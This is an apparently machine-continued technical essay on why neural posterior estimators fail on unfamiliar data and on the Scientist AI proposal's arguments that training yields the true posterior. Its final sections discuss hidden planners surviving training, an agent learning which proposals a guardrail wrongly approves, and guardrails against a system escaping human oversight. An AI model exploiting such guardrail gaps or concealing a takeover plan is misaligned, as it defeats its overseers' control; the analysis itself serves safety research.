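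Suppose neither hypothesis in the drug example is right. MCMC would still spend 72% of its steps on A, which is wrong but follows from the prior and likelihood. According to *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026), MCMC under misspecification ends up at the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the real process, measured by KL divergence. A network given data unlike its training data might report 72%, 39% or 5% for A, depending on how it happened to extrapolate.

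The contrast assumes that the chain has converged. Hermans and colleagues point out that no known test can establish this with certainty, even when the likelihood is easy to compute.

In another experiment, Schmitt and colleagues trained a network to infer the style of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, then gave it the digits from 5 to 9. Its typical error in the style variables rose from 0.11 to between 0.75 and 0.99, depending on the digit. Extreme styles of the familiar digits gave an error of 0.42. A second network also received the identity of the digit, which made the errors larger in five of these six cases. The errors were measured against the true style, so some of the error might remain even with an exact posterior.

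The network can fail even on data that look ordinary. In *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023) searched for the changes to the data that would shift the network's posterior most, and found that barely visible changes could shift it drastically. Such changes rarely arise by chance, but someone like the manufacturer in the earlier example could look for them. The paper proposes penalizing the network during training for being too sensitive to its input, which makes it somewhat less accurate.

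### Training with the divergence reversed

Developers train some networks to minimize the reverse divergence, KL(*q* ‖ *P*). They sample hypotheses from the network's distribution, *q*, and compare the network's probability for each with its true posterior weight. They must be able to compute the likelihood, but they don't need to know which hypothesis produced the data, so they can train on data from any source, including the real world.

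The two directions also lead to different errors when the network can't match the posterior exactly. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues explain that NPE's direction tends to spread probability too widely to cover every peak, while the reverse direction tends to concentrate it on a single peak.

*Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher et al., 2025) compares the two on unfamiliar data. In one test, the networks estimated posteriors under the assumption that a small neural network had generated the data, but the data came from a Gaussian process, a flexible way of generating random curves. The table gives the squared error of predictions made with hypotheses sampled from each posterior.

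| Training | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| NPE, simulated data | 8.56 |
| Reverse divergence, simulated data | 0.120 |
| Reverse divergence, Gaussian-process data | 0.055 |

Most of the gap between the first two rows probably has a cause other than unfamiliar data. On familiar data from a similar one-dimensional problem, NPE's error was already about 16, compared with 0.4 for the reverse divergence. The assumed model has many equally good settings, and NPE seems to have spread its probability over the poor settings between them. The last two rows are better evidence of how unfamiliar data affects NPE, since they differ only in the training data, and training on the right kind of data halved the error.

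One good hypothesis can predict well on its own, so a low prediction error doesn't mean that the posterior is right. The task of locating the centres of two clusters has several equally good answers, and on this task NPE's samples were closer to those from MCMC.

Learning from simulations carried over to some real problems. Mittal and colleagues tested their networks on public datasets without retraining. On the harder classification tasks, hypotheses drawn at random from the prior were right 51% of the time. One network design reached 62% with NPE and 78% with the reverse divergence.

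### What these errors imply about search

All these studies measure a network's outputs, and none shows that a network searches internally. Many of the NPE networks use normalizing flows, which turn random noise into samples through a fixed series of reversible steps. Like Ko and Domke's network, these flows need no separate candidates, yet they make large errors on unfamiliar data, so a direct mapping can evidently fail without any search.

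Overconfidence is not a clear sign of an internal search either. A search that kept only a few high-scoring hypotheses would exclude too many others and make the credible regions too small, but so would training the network on too few simulations.

Networks that learn a likelihood or a ratio are more informative because their output is itself a learned score. Cannon and colleagues' example therefore shows directly that a score trained for Bayesian inference can be accurate on familiar data and badly wrong elsewhere. It is unknown whether a score inside a network would go wrong in the same way, though it would presumably learn from the same simulations.

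### Detecting unfamiliar data

The most direct protection is to notice when the data are unlike the training simulations. Schmitt and colleagues do this with the summary numbers. They add a second term to the loss,

−E_sim[ log *q*(*h* | *D*) ] + γ · MMD²

where the MMD is the distance between the summaries of simulated data and a standard Gaussian distribution, and γ sets how much it counts. After training, familiar data should have summaries that look Gaussian. The program then measures how far the summaries of new data lie from those of simulated data, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds what 95% of simulated samples would show.

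In the reaction-time experiment, this distance rose and fell with the error in the posterior. It was 0.45 for clean data, 1.18 for data with slow responses and 2.68 for data with quick guesses. The distance is useful in practice because the error is normally unknown, and computing the distance requires no MCMC run.

A harder experiment used a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany. The researchers generated data from three altered versions of the model, each lacking one component. With a single time series, the test detected the three alterations in 99.8%, 79% and 63% of cases. With five series, it detected them in nearly all cases. The test did not flag the real German data from March and April 2020.

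The test can miss changes that the summaries don't reflect. With only two summaries in the Gaussian problem, it did not detect unexpected noise, though the noise also had little effect on the posterior. Adding summaries made the test more sensitive but also made the posterior easier to distort. Checking the output instead is not a safe alternative, because Schmitt and colleagues found that a wrong posterior can look reasonable.

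A warning that a dataset is unfamiliar also doesn't provide a better estimate of the posterior. If only a few datasets are flagged, running MCMC on them may be enough. But a system that has to answer novel questions would get many such warnings, often on the questions that matter most.

### Training on contaminated or real data

Developers can also widen the training distribution. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) reports that networks trained only on clean data were highly sensitive to contamination, and that adding contaminated data to the training set made them more robust. Kühmichel and colleagues note that this somewhat reduces accuracy on clean data. Developers also have to anticipate roughly what kind of contamination will occur.

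*Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (Ward, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) adds an explicit model of how real data might differ from simulations. The method performed well on a range of artificial examples in which plain NPE gave misleading and erratic posteriors. But it needs an MCMC run for each dataset, so it loses much of the speed of amortization.

General improvements to the network have been less successful. Cannon and colleagues tried averaging several networks and using a training method that favours solutions whose loss changes little when the parameters change. Both helped somewhat, but neither always prevented failure.

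Self-consistency losses use real data without needing to know the right answer. Bayes' rule implies that

P(*h*) · P(*D* | *h*) / P(*h* | *D*)

has the same value for every hypothesis, namely the normalizing sum. In the drug example, it is 0.00174 for both A and B. If the network reports 0.39 for A and 0.61 for B, the ratio becomes 0.0032 for A and 0.0008 for B. The fourfold difference is exactly the 2-bit score error from before. A loss that penalizes such differences pushes the network toward the true posterior on whatever data the developers supply.

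*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) applies these losses to real observations. According to the paper, unlike many other remedies, the method improves robustness without sacrificing accuracy, slowing the network, or changing the target from the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Kühmichel and colleagues include it among the losses that can improve robustness, but describe the whole problem as an active area of research.

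The loss can only compare hypotheses that the program samples. If the program samples them from the network's estimated posterior, and that posterior omits a good explanation entirely, the remaining hypotheses can be perfectly consistent with one another, and the loss never compares them with the omitted one.

### Reweighting by the true posterior weight

Where the likelihood can be computed, importance sampling can correct a network's answer. Each hypothesis drawn from the network gets an importance weight, which is its true posterior weight divided by the network's probability for it. In the example, the network reports 0.61 for B, so a typical hundred draws contain 61 of B and 39 of A. Each draw of A gets four times the weight of a draw of B, which brings A's share back to 72%.

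This works only if the network proposes the right hypotheses often enough. Suppose the network gives B a probability of 0.1%. B then has a 61% chance of never coming up in 500 draws, and if it never does, the corrected probability that the drug is toxic is 1% instead of 26%. The usual diagnostic checks whether a few draws have much larger importance weights than the rest. When B never comes up, every draw is A, so all the weights are equal and the answer looks reliable. Cremer and colleagues warn of this problem when the proposals miss an important peak of the posterior.

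Kühmichel and colleagues recommend a version of importance sampling for datasets that trigger an alarm, if a likelihood is available. For many simulators it isn't, which is why developers chose a network in the first place. They could train a second network to estimate the likelihood, but it would learn from the same simulations, so the same data would be unfamiliar to it too.

In Cannon and colleagues' example, the learned likelihood was itself highly inaccurate and favoured values of *θ* that the NPE network never proposed. Reweighting the network's proposals by this likelihood would have replaced one wrong answer with another. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) proves that outliers in the data can shift the posterior from a learned likelihood without limit. Robustness to outliers is a stricter standard than agreement with MCMC, since outliers can also shift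 an exact posterior a long way.

If the two networks make matching errors, neither reweighting nor self-consistency will reveal them. Suppose the second network estimates A's likelihood as 0.005 instead of 0.02. The estimated weight of A falls from 0.00125 to 0.00031 and B's stays at 0.00049, so B's estimated posterior probability is 0.61. If the first network also estimates 0.61 for B, the self-consistency ratio is 0.0008 for both hypotheses and every draw has the same importance weight. Both checks therefore pass, even though B's estimated probability is more than twice the true value.

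## What a strictly proper loss fixes and what it leaves open

Most of the networks in the previous section were trained with a strictly proper loss, yet many gave badly wrong posteriors on unfamiliar data. Such a loss is lowest only when the network outputs the true probabilities, but it covers only the queries included in training, weights them by how often they occur, and depends only on the network's outputs. These gaps matter for Scientist AI, whose proponents combine a strictly proper loss with further formal requirements (covered in the next section).

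### What zero excess loss implies

Let P(*y* | *x*) be the true probability of answer *y* to query *x*, and *q*(*y* | *x*) the probability that the network reports. Training draws a query, draws an answer to it from P, and charges the network −log *q*(*y* | *x*). The expected loss on query *x* is

−Σ P(*y* | *x*) · log *q*(*y* | *x*) = −Σ P(*y* | *x*) · log P(*y* | *x*) + Σ P(*y* | *x*) · log [P(*y* | *x*) / *q*(*y* | *x*)]

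The first term on the right is the entropy of the true answer, which the network can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true answer to the network's. Averaging over training queries gives

excess loss = E<sub>*x*</sub>[ KL( P(· | *x*) ‖ *q*(· | *x*) ) ]

The divergence is never negative. Since log *t* ≤ *t* − 1, with equality only at *t* = 1,

−KL(P ‖ *q*) = Σ P · log(*q*/P) ≤ Σ P · (*q*/P − 1) ≤ 0

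and both sides are zero only if *q* equals P for every answer. An excess loss of zero therefore means that the network is right on every query that training covers, apart from exceptions with a total probability of zero. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) gives the general version, in which every proper loss splits into an entropy and a divergence of its own.

Developers can use a strictly proper loss without knowing P. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) draw a task from a prior, generate a dataset from it, hide one label and train a network to predict that label from the rest. The hidden label is a random draw from the Bayesian posterior predictive, so the loss equals the network's average divergence from that distribution plus a constant. On Gaussian processes, where the exact posterior predictive is known, the network's predictions were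 almost indistinguishable from it and improved with more training datasets.

Low excess loss is also a stronger test than calibration. A network that always returned the prior would pass a calibration test, but its excess log loss would be large wherever the data are informative.

Reaching zero excess loss requires unlimited simulations and a network flexible enough to represent the posterior, as *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) notes. Even with both, the loss leaves some problems unsolved.

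### Queries that training does not cover

Suppose a network ranks hypotheses by the score

log₂ P(*D* | *h*) − *k* · length(*h*)

The prior from the first section halves with each extra bit, so the correct value of *k* is 1. If every training query compares hypotheses of equal length, the second term is the same for all candidates and cancels when the network converts scores into probabilities. Every value of *k* then gives the right posterior and zero excess loss.

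In the drug example, hypothesis A is 4 bits long and B is 10, so *k* now matters. The last column of the table shows the excess loss this query would have if training had included it.

| *k* | Probability of B | Estimated chance that the drug is toxic | Excess loss on this query (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 87% | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 68% | 0.50 |
| 1 (correct) | 28% | 26% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 0.84 |

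The loss leaves more than a single coefficient undetermined here. If a hypothesis's score doesn't depend on its rivals, zero excess loss determines the difference in score between any two hypotheses compared in a query. Adding these differences determines it for any two hypotheses connected by a chain of comparisons. When queries only compare hypotheses of equal length, no chain connects hypotheses of different lengths, so the network could add any function of length to its scores without changing its loss.

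A few queries like the drug example would rule out *k* = 0, but a smaller error could remain after training. If 1% of training queries were like that example, a *k* of 0.9 would give B a probability of 37% on those queries and add only about 0.0002 nats to the average loss. For two hypotheses that differ by 200 bits, the same *k* would shift the odds between them by 20 bits, a factor of about a million.

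In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested a close laboratory counterpart of this example by training transformers to predict random sequences. Each symbol depends either on the one before it (order 1) or on the previous three (order 3). Any order-1 process is a special case of an order-3 process, so the more complex explanation always fits at least as well. Under Bayes' rule, the simpler explanation still has the higher posterior probability when it is sufficient, because the order-3 explanation spreads its probability over many more possible processes. For a sequence of 300 symbols drawn from an alphabet of three, their approximate formula gives a complexity penalty of 17 nats for order 1 and 154 nats for order 3.

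Transformers trained on both order-1 and order-3 sequences learned to prefer the simpler explanation, and used order-1 statistics for order-1 sequences. Those trained only on order-3 sequences used order-3 statistics for everything, which was correct for their training distribution, where simpler processes almost never occur. The preference for simplicity evidently came from training queries on which it made a difference.

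Incidental features of training determine whatever the loss leaves open. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on data like the training data. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The spread was much smaller for some other changes to the images, such as brightness, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

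The same happened with reported probabilities. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of them were almost identically calibrated on images from four familiar types of camera, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type that was absent from training.

Pairs of the image classifiers disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images and on 51% of photographs of objects in more varied positions and settings. By analogy, two inference networks with the same training loss could end up with different values of *k*, and comparing separately trained networks might reveal the problem. But if the architecture or training method pushed every network toward the same wrong *k*, the networks would agree and the comparison would not detect the error.

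### Queries that training covers only rarely

In practice, training stops at a small but nonzero excess loss. If a share ε of training queries has an average divergence of *K*, the excess loss is at least ε*K*. An excess of 0.001 nats therefore allows a divergence of 10 nats on one query in ten thousand, provided the divergence on the others is zero. When the true answer is certain, a divergence of 10 nats means the network gives that answer a probability of one in 22,000.

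The same inequality limits how common large errors can be. Reporting 0.61 for B instead of 0.28 gives a divergence of 0.22 nats, so with an excess loss of 0.001 nats, at most 0.45% of training queries could have an error that large.

Such an excess is hard to detect. Developers observe the total loss, which includes the entropy of the true answers, and they usually don't know that entropy. Even if they did, they would need about a million test queries to estimate the average loss to within 0.001 nats, assuming the loss on single queries has a standard deviation of 1 nat. A test set of 10,000 queries has a 37% chance of containing no queries of the kind that occurs once in ten thousand.

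The frequencies of different kinds of question can also change after training. If a kind that made up one in ten thousand training questions makes up a tenth of users' questions, the average excess loss in use is 1 nat, a thousand times the average in training.

Some data are so rare that, in practice, it makes no difference whether the simulator can produce them. In the example from Cannon and colleagues, the simulator could in principle have produced the reported standard deviation of 2.2, so a network with exactly zero excess would have handled it correctly. But the probability of the simulator producing that value is below 10⁻⁴⁸.

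Log loss helps with rare queries because it grows without limit as the probability the network gives the right answer approaches zero. A network that is badly wrong on a rare query therefore gets a strong correction whenever that query comes up, so longer training should fix errors on queries that are merely uncommon.

### Correct outputs from incorrect scores

Suppose an internal search proposes hypothesis *h* with probability *r*(*h*) and then keeps it with probability proportional to exp(*s*(*h*)), where *s* is the learned score in nats. The output is proportional to

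*r*(*h*) · exp(*s*(*h*))

and training only has to get this product right. Adding any amount *c*(*h*) to the score and dividing the proposal probability by exp(*c*(*h*)) changes neither the output nor the loss.

In the drug example, suppose the search proposes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and B's score is 2 bits too high relative to A's. The score overweights B by a factor of four, but the search proposes it a quarter as often as A, so the errors cancel and the network correctly outputs 0.28 for B. On a new subject, the search might propose both equally often. The score error would then have its full effect, and the network would output 0.61. It would also output 0.61 if a more thorough search always included both hypotheses and the network compared them by score alone. If later layers compensate for a wrong score, that correction could also fail on new queries.

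D'Amour and colleagues give a simple case of such cancellation in a standard epidemic model. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is how fast the disease spreads and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 and a β of 0.7 with a *D* of 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day. They fit the early data equally well, but infections peak at 30% of the population with the first pair and 4.5% with the second. The data in their experiment came from the model itself, so the ambiguity did not result from using the wrong model. The pair that the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of *D*.

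Neural networks can also predict well without representing the quantities that generated their data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. The search produced a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. With a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search produced Newton's law every time.

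Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and retrained them to report the board. The networks often reported the wrong board, but it still had the same legal moves as the real one. They seem to have kept as much information about the board as they needed to predict moves. Because these tests involve further training, they show how a network extrapolates and give only indirect evidence of what it computes.

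Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the planetary failure on the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the past positions during training. In their simpler version of the task, what the network represented then depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100, a linear probe could read off the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two, the probe could read off the force almost perfectly, but the ellipse less well.

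Both networks predicted orbits, and the one that represented ellipses was more accurate over long periods. So the training loss alone did not determine which quantities a network represented. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based network would work in truly unfamiliar situations, but did not test this.

Low loss in an inference network is therefore evidence that its posteriors are accurate on training queries, but much weaker evidence that its internal score is accurate. Checking the score would require measuring it directly, for example as outlined earlier.

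### Losses that barely register some errors

A strictly proper loss has its lowest expected value only at the true probabilities, but that value may rise very slowly away from them. Suppose a hypothesis has a true probability of 0.1% and the network reports one in a billion. The expected log loss is then about 0.013 nats above its minimum. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, is also strictly proper, but its expected value is only 0.000002 above its minimum, so it hardly distinguishes an unlikely explanation from an almost impossible one.

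Score matching has a more serious problem of this kind. Here "score" means the slope of the log probability density, not the learned scores discussed so far. Training a network to match this slope is popular because the slope doesn't depend on the normalizing constant. But if a distribution has two well-separated peaks, the slope near each peak depends almost entirely on that peak. The relative weight of the peaks affects the slope only in the gap between them, where there are hardly any data.

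Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, measured this with two bell curves. When the data were split equally between the peaks but the model gave one peak 10% and the other 90%, the score-matching loss was only 0.00000004 above its minimum, while the excess log loss for the same mistake is about 0.51 nats. If the gap between the peaks has exactly zero probability, *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) describes score matching as "completely blind" to the weights. This resembles training on equal-length hypotheses, where nothing connects the two groups either.

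In inference, separate peaks may represent rival explanations, with each peak's weight giving the probability of its explanation, so this error would affect the probabilities we want to estimate.

Diffusion models, which generate samples by gradually removing noise, largely avoid the problem. They learn slopes at many noise levels, and with enough noise the peaks overlap and the weights affect the slope where there are plenty of data. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, prove that

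(error in the weight)² ≤ loss / *L*

where the loss is the excess averaged over noise levels and *L* measures how sensitive it is to the weight. With a loss of 0.0001, the weight could be off by 0.1 if *L* is 0.01, but only by 0.01 if *L* is 1.

For mixtures of Gaussians, they also prove a lower bound on *L*. On benchmark data, the measured sensitivity predicted how accurately trained models recovered the weights. The result depends on the choice of noise levels, and a poor choice can make a model exaggerate one peak. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) warns, however, that the blindness may persist overall because the loss also averages over noise levels at which the peaks are still separate.

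### The case that training would find the true weight

Developers of an inference network can do more about these gaps than developers of an image classifier, because they can generate their own queries. They also don't have to include every comparison, because chains of comparisons fix score differences. *N* − 1 well-chosen comparisons are enough to connect *N* hypotheses, although small errors can add up along a long chain. The transformers that Deora and colleagues trained on both orders show that a model can learn the right penalty for complexity from a mixture of simple and complex cases.

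Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, study a problem in which each of *n* counts comes from a Poisson distribution with its own unknown rate, and the rates come from an unknown distribution. They generate training data from random distributions that place all their probability on a handful of points. They prove that the exact Bayesian estimate under this training scheme is close to the best possible for every distribution of rates within a known range, including kinds that training never generates. This works because the scheme puts enough probability near each of these distributions that the data can be used to identify roughly the right one. The theorem assumes that the network comes close to the exact Bayesian estimate, and they support this assumption with experiments. The range and the Poisson form must also be the same as in training.

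On inputs longer than those in training, these networks give the evidence too little weight. Their output depends on the proportions of different counts, not the number of counts, so extra data that leave the proportions unchanged have no effect. This amounts to raising the likelihood to a power below 1. In the counting problem, the estimates stay accurate because there are enough data to identify the rates anyway. With little data, the same error could matter a great deal. In the drug example, an identical second observation should raise the probability of B from 28% to 91%, but a network trained on single observations might leave it at 28%.

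Off-policy training, which computes the loss on candidates that the network's own search would seldom propose, can stop errors from cancelling. Suppose developers train the search with proposals split 80/20 between A and B on some queries and 50/50 on others. A score that is 2 bits too high for B then has zero excess loss on the first kind of query and 0.22 nats on the second. A score that is the same on both kinds must be correct to have zero excess loss on both. Developers can vary the proposals this way for a search in ordinary code, and for a GFlowNet, whose training routes they choose. They can't set the proposals of a search inside the network, so they would have to vary the queries and hope that the internal proposals varied too.

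Consistency constraints can be applied to queries whose correct answer is unknown. The self-consistency loss from the previous section takes the ratio of true posterior weight to reported probability for each hypothesis and penalizes differences in that ratio between hypotheses. With *k* = 0, the ratio is 64 times larger for A than for B, so the loss would immediately reveal the missing length term. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* proves that this loss is strictly proper for data from any source, as long as the likelihood is known.

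The paper's test problem had ten unknown means, with simulated data centred on zero. Plain NPE failed completely on data centred on 2 or more. Adding the self-consistency loss on 32 unlabeled datasets centred on 3 gave almost perfect posteriors, even for data several standard deviations from everything in training.

The guarantee no longer holds if the likelihood is also learned, because of the matching errors described in the previous section. Requiring only that the network's probabilities be consistent with one another is a weaker condition still, and every value of *k* meets it, because each gives exact Bayesian inference under a different prior, proportional to 2^(−*k* × length).

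Simplicity may also favor the true posterior weight. A wrong score can work on the training queries only if another error cancels it, and each new kind of query adds a condition that the two errors must jointly meet. The true weight meets every condition with one rule, so it may be the simplest score that works everywhere. If training tends to find simple solutions, it should be more likely to find the true weight when the training queries are more varied.

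What this argument supports depends on how broad the training is. If training compares only hypotheses of equal length, the simplest score leaves out length, which is the *k* = 0 case that puts B at 96%. The argument also assumes that the network can compute the true weight, which is often infeasible. When it can't, training favours the approximation with the smallest average error on the training distribution, which can still have large errors on queries that are rare there.

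## The Scientist AI argument that training leads to the posterior

The Scientist AI proposal is to train a system on an objective that covers every query it might receive and reaches its minimum only when every answer equals the Bayesian posterior. If developers could build such an objective and get close to that minimum, a flawed internal score would either leave the answers unharmed or raise the loss until training corrected it. Proponents also argue that training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor on the way to the minimum.

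### One optimum for every query

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues start from the fact that a GFlowNet with zero loss samples exactly from its target. The target is the posterior when sampling theories and the posterior predictive when answering questions. Each of these distributions is unique, so there is only one solution for training to approach as computation increases.

The Scientist AI paper contrasts this with two familiar kinds of training. A language model that imitates human text is limited by the available text, whereas the inference machine learns from examples that the world model can generate without limit. In reinforcement learning, more computation can help a system discover behaviour that earns a high reward but nobody wanted, such as tampering with the reward signal.

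The 2026 paper makes the unique optimum a formal requirement. Let Pₙ be the posterior given a fixed dataset of *n* records, and let *Q* be the Predictor's answers to a fixed family of queries. Training must minimize an objective *J* with

*J*(Pₙ) = 0, and *J*(*Q*) > 0 for every *Q* ≠ Pₙ

Here *Q* differs from Pₙ if they disagree on even one query. This requirement is stronger than using a strictly proper loss on whatever queries training includes. In the earlier example, a score that ignored length had zero excess loss because training compared only hypotheses of equal length. Under this requirement its loss would be positive, since the family also includes queries that compare short hypotheses with long ones. The loss could still be zero with a wrong score, but only if other errors cancelled the score's error on every query, and then every answer would be correct.

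Developers still have to construct such an objective. A GFlowNet loss is one only if its rewards are the true posterior weights, but Scientist AI may have to use learned estimates of those weights.

The 2025 paper also names an exception, which arises when a condition has probability zero. A conditional probability is the probability that a claim and its condition are both true, divided by the probability of the condition. In this case that is zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the objective. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden process could use this freedom to influence the world through its answers, so they would reject contradictory queries.

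They would also reject some queries whose condition is merely very improbable. Suppose a condition has probability 10⁻¹² and the correct answer is 10%. If the system calculates the answer as a ratio of two separate estimates, overestimating the numerator by 0.5 × 10⁻¹² raises the answer to 60%.

### From the optimum to a trained network

Training may not get near the optimum, even if the optimum is unique. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that a network may miss whole groups of good theories, or find a good theory but get its details slightly wrong. They consider the second problem easier. They would have the system estimate how far off its own probabilities might be, then set a stricter limit on risky actions when that margin is wide. They call this margin computational uncertainty, because more computation reduces it even without new data.

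In the 2026 paper, convergence is an assumption. Let λ be the distribution of queries the system receives after training, and *Q*ₜ the Predictor after *t* training steps. The assumption is that some sequence of error limits δₜ shrinks to zero while

λ( |*Q*ₜ(*y* | *x*) − Pₙ(*y* | *x*)| > δₜ ) → 0

Under this assumption, the share of deployment queries with an error above the limit also shrinks to zero. Bengio and colleagues use this to prove that the Predictor becomes cautious. For example, it should almost never report more than 95% when the posterior is below 90%. The proof takes one step, because every such report is off by more than 5 percentage points, and the assumption already makes errors that large rare.

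The case for accuracy therefore depends mostly on this assumption. It is plausible for queries that resemble those in training, but the networks in earlier sections often failed on unfamiliar data even though they were trained with a proper loss. Scientist AI's developers could reduce that risk by generating a much wider range of queries.

Bengio and colleagues add that, after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare these queries to experiments in a new regime that overturn an established theory. Rare errors matter more when a search chooses among the answers. If the Predictor is wildly overconfident about one statement in a million, a single random question will almost certainly not involve such a statement, but a search that scores 100,000 random statements has about a 10% chance of including one and would probably rank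 it near the top.

### The Explainer as an explicit search

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the Predictor as an interactive, "queryable" network of theories. For hard questions, the system queries it repeatedly in a search that runs outside the network:

1. The Explainer proposes a few unobserved statements that bear on the question, and sometimes how they depend on one another.
2. The Predictor estimates how probable each statement is, and the program draws truth values with those probabilities.
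3. The Predictor answers the question given those truth values.
4. The program repeats this with other sets of statements and averages the answers.

If the evidence includes someone's claim, the Explainer must propose the claim itself as one of the statements. The Predictor then assigns a probability to "the drug is safe" as well as to "the manufacturer said that the drug is safe". This trains it to estimate whether claims are true in subjects where the data consist almost entirely of what people said.

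The Explainer only chooses what to consider, so the Predictor's probabilities are the learned score in this search. In the drug example, suppose the Explainer proposes the statement "hypothesis B is true" and the Predictor assigns it a probability of 61% instead of the correct 28%. Drawing more samples would then make the toxicity estimate more precise, but it would still be too high.

The design avoids some of the problems with maximizing. It averages over answers, and a statement that the Explainer proposes can still turn out to be false. Leaving out a statement is also less harmful than dropping a hypothesis from a list, because the Predictor's answer should still allow for whatever the Explainer omitted.

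However, the Explainer's training could reintroduce selection. The 2025 paper suggests training the system to find short explanations that reduce its uncertainty about the answer. An explanation that makes the Predictor confident for a bad reason also reduces uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues reply in the 2026 paper that an argument that only looks plausible must contain inconsistent probabilities, which the objective penalizes. This would catch many bad arguments, but not a consistent error such as the wrong penalty for length, which gives coherent answers under the wrong prior.

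The 2025 paper warns that optimizing against an overconfident world model finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model, and proposes considering many theories to prevent this. In an interview with the careers research organization 80,000 Hours, Bengio discussed a similar problem, in which a separately trained agent could learn which proposals the guardrail (the check that blocks risky outputs) wrongly approves. He called defence against a fully adversarial agent "hopeless".

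Bengio's answer is to train both parts together in one network and keep the agent from optimizing hard wherever the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. The same approach could restrain an Explainer. It depends on the network's uncertainty being high where its estimates are wrong, and the posterior estimators discussed earlier often gave wrong estimates with high confidence on unfamiliar data. He said the formal guarantees do not rely on these uncertainty estimates.

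### Why hidden planning should be costly

The 2025 paper gives two reasons to doubt that a hidden agenda would survive training. The first is that including instructions for a hidden agent would make a theory in the world model less probable. The instructions make the theory longer to describe, and 10 extra bits divide its prior by 1,024. They would probably also make the theory fit the data less well.

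The other concerns the network that answers questions. This network could always use more computation than it has, so working out a plan to take over would leave less for predictions and make some of them worse.

This second argument gives some reason to expect training to remove a hidden planner whose work contributes nothing to the answers. But an internal search over hypotheses serves to improve the answers, so the same shortage of computation would favour such a search, along with a score that is quick to calculate but only approximately correct.

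### The theorem on dangerous Predictors

The 2026 paper's main theorem concerns the period before training reaches the optimum. The designers specify a harmful event *H*, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log odds of *H* compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it with this guardrail would still raise the log odds of *H*, as calculated from the true posterior, by more than a chosen limit.

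Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their loss. The bound uses two numbers:

- *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are random, before training.
- *C* is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band.

After any number of training steps,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ *C* · *R*

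This follows from writing the probability as a sum over bands, where each term is the chance that training has reached the band times the share of dangerous Predictors there. Before training, that share is at most *R*, and training multiplies it by at most *C*, so it is at most *C* · *R* in every band. Since the chances of being in the various bands add up to 1, the whole sum is also at most *C* · *R*.

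If *R* is 10⁻¹² and *C* is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. If *C* is 10¹², the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. The paper acknowledges that the theorem is simple algebra given a limit on *C*, and that neither number can be calculated directly in practice. The argument therefore depends on the reasons for thinking that both are small.

*R* should be small because causing *H* would take many underestimates of harm that fit together, and most sets of errors would not fit together in this way. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates this with Go. If one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 moves, a player choosing at random wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

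Trained Go programs nevertheless win routinely, because training rewards winning. Rarity among random networks therefore offers little protection unless *C* is also small. The proponents agree, and they expect *C* to be small because of consequence-invariance, which means that training receives no signal about what deploying the answers would cause. Without such a signal, they argue, training could favor dangerous Predictors only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as accuracy.

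Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialized network could not do without incredible luck. The theorem is less reassuring than this suggests, because *R* also covers the low-loss bands, where a random network already happens to predict the world accurately. The fraction of dangerous networks in those bands is much harder to estimate than for random networks in general, and researchers could never find enough of them by chance to check.

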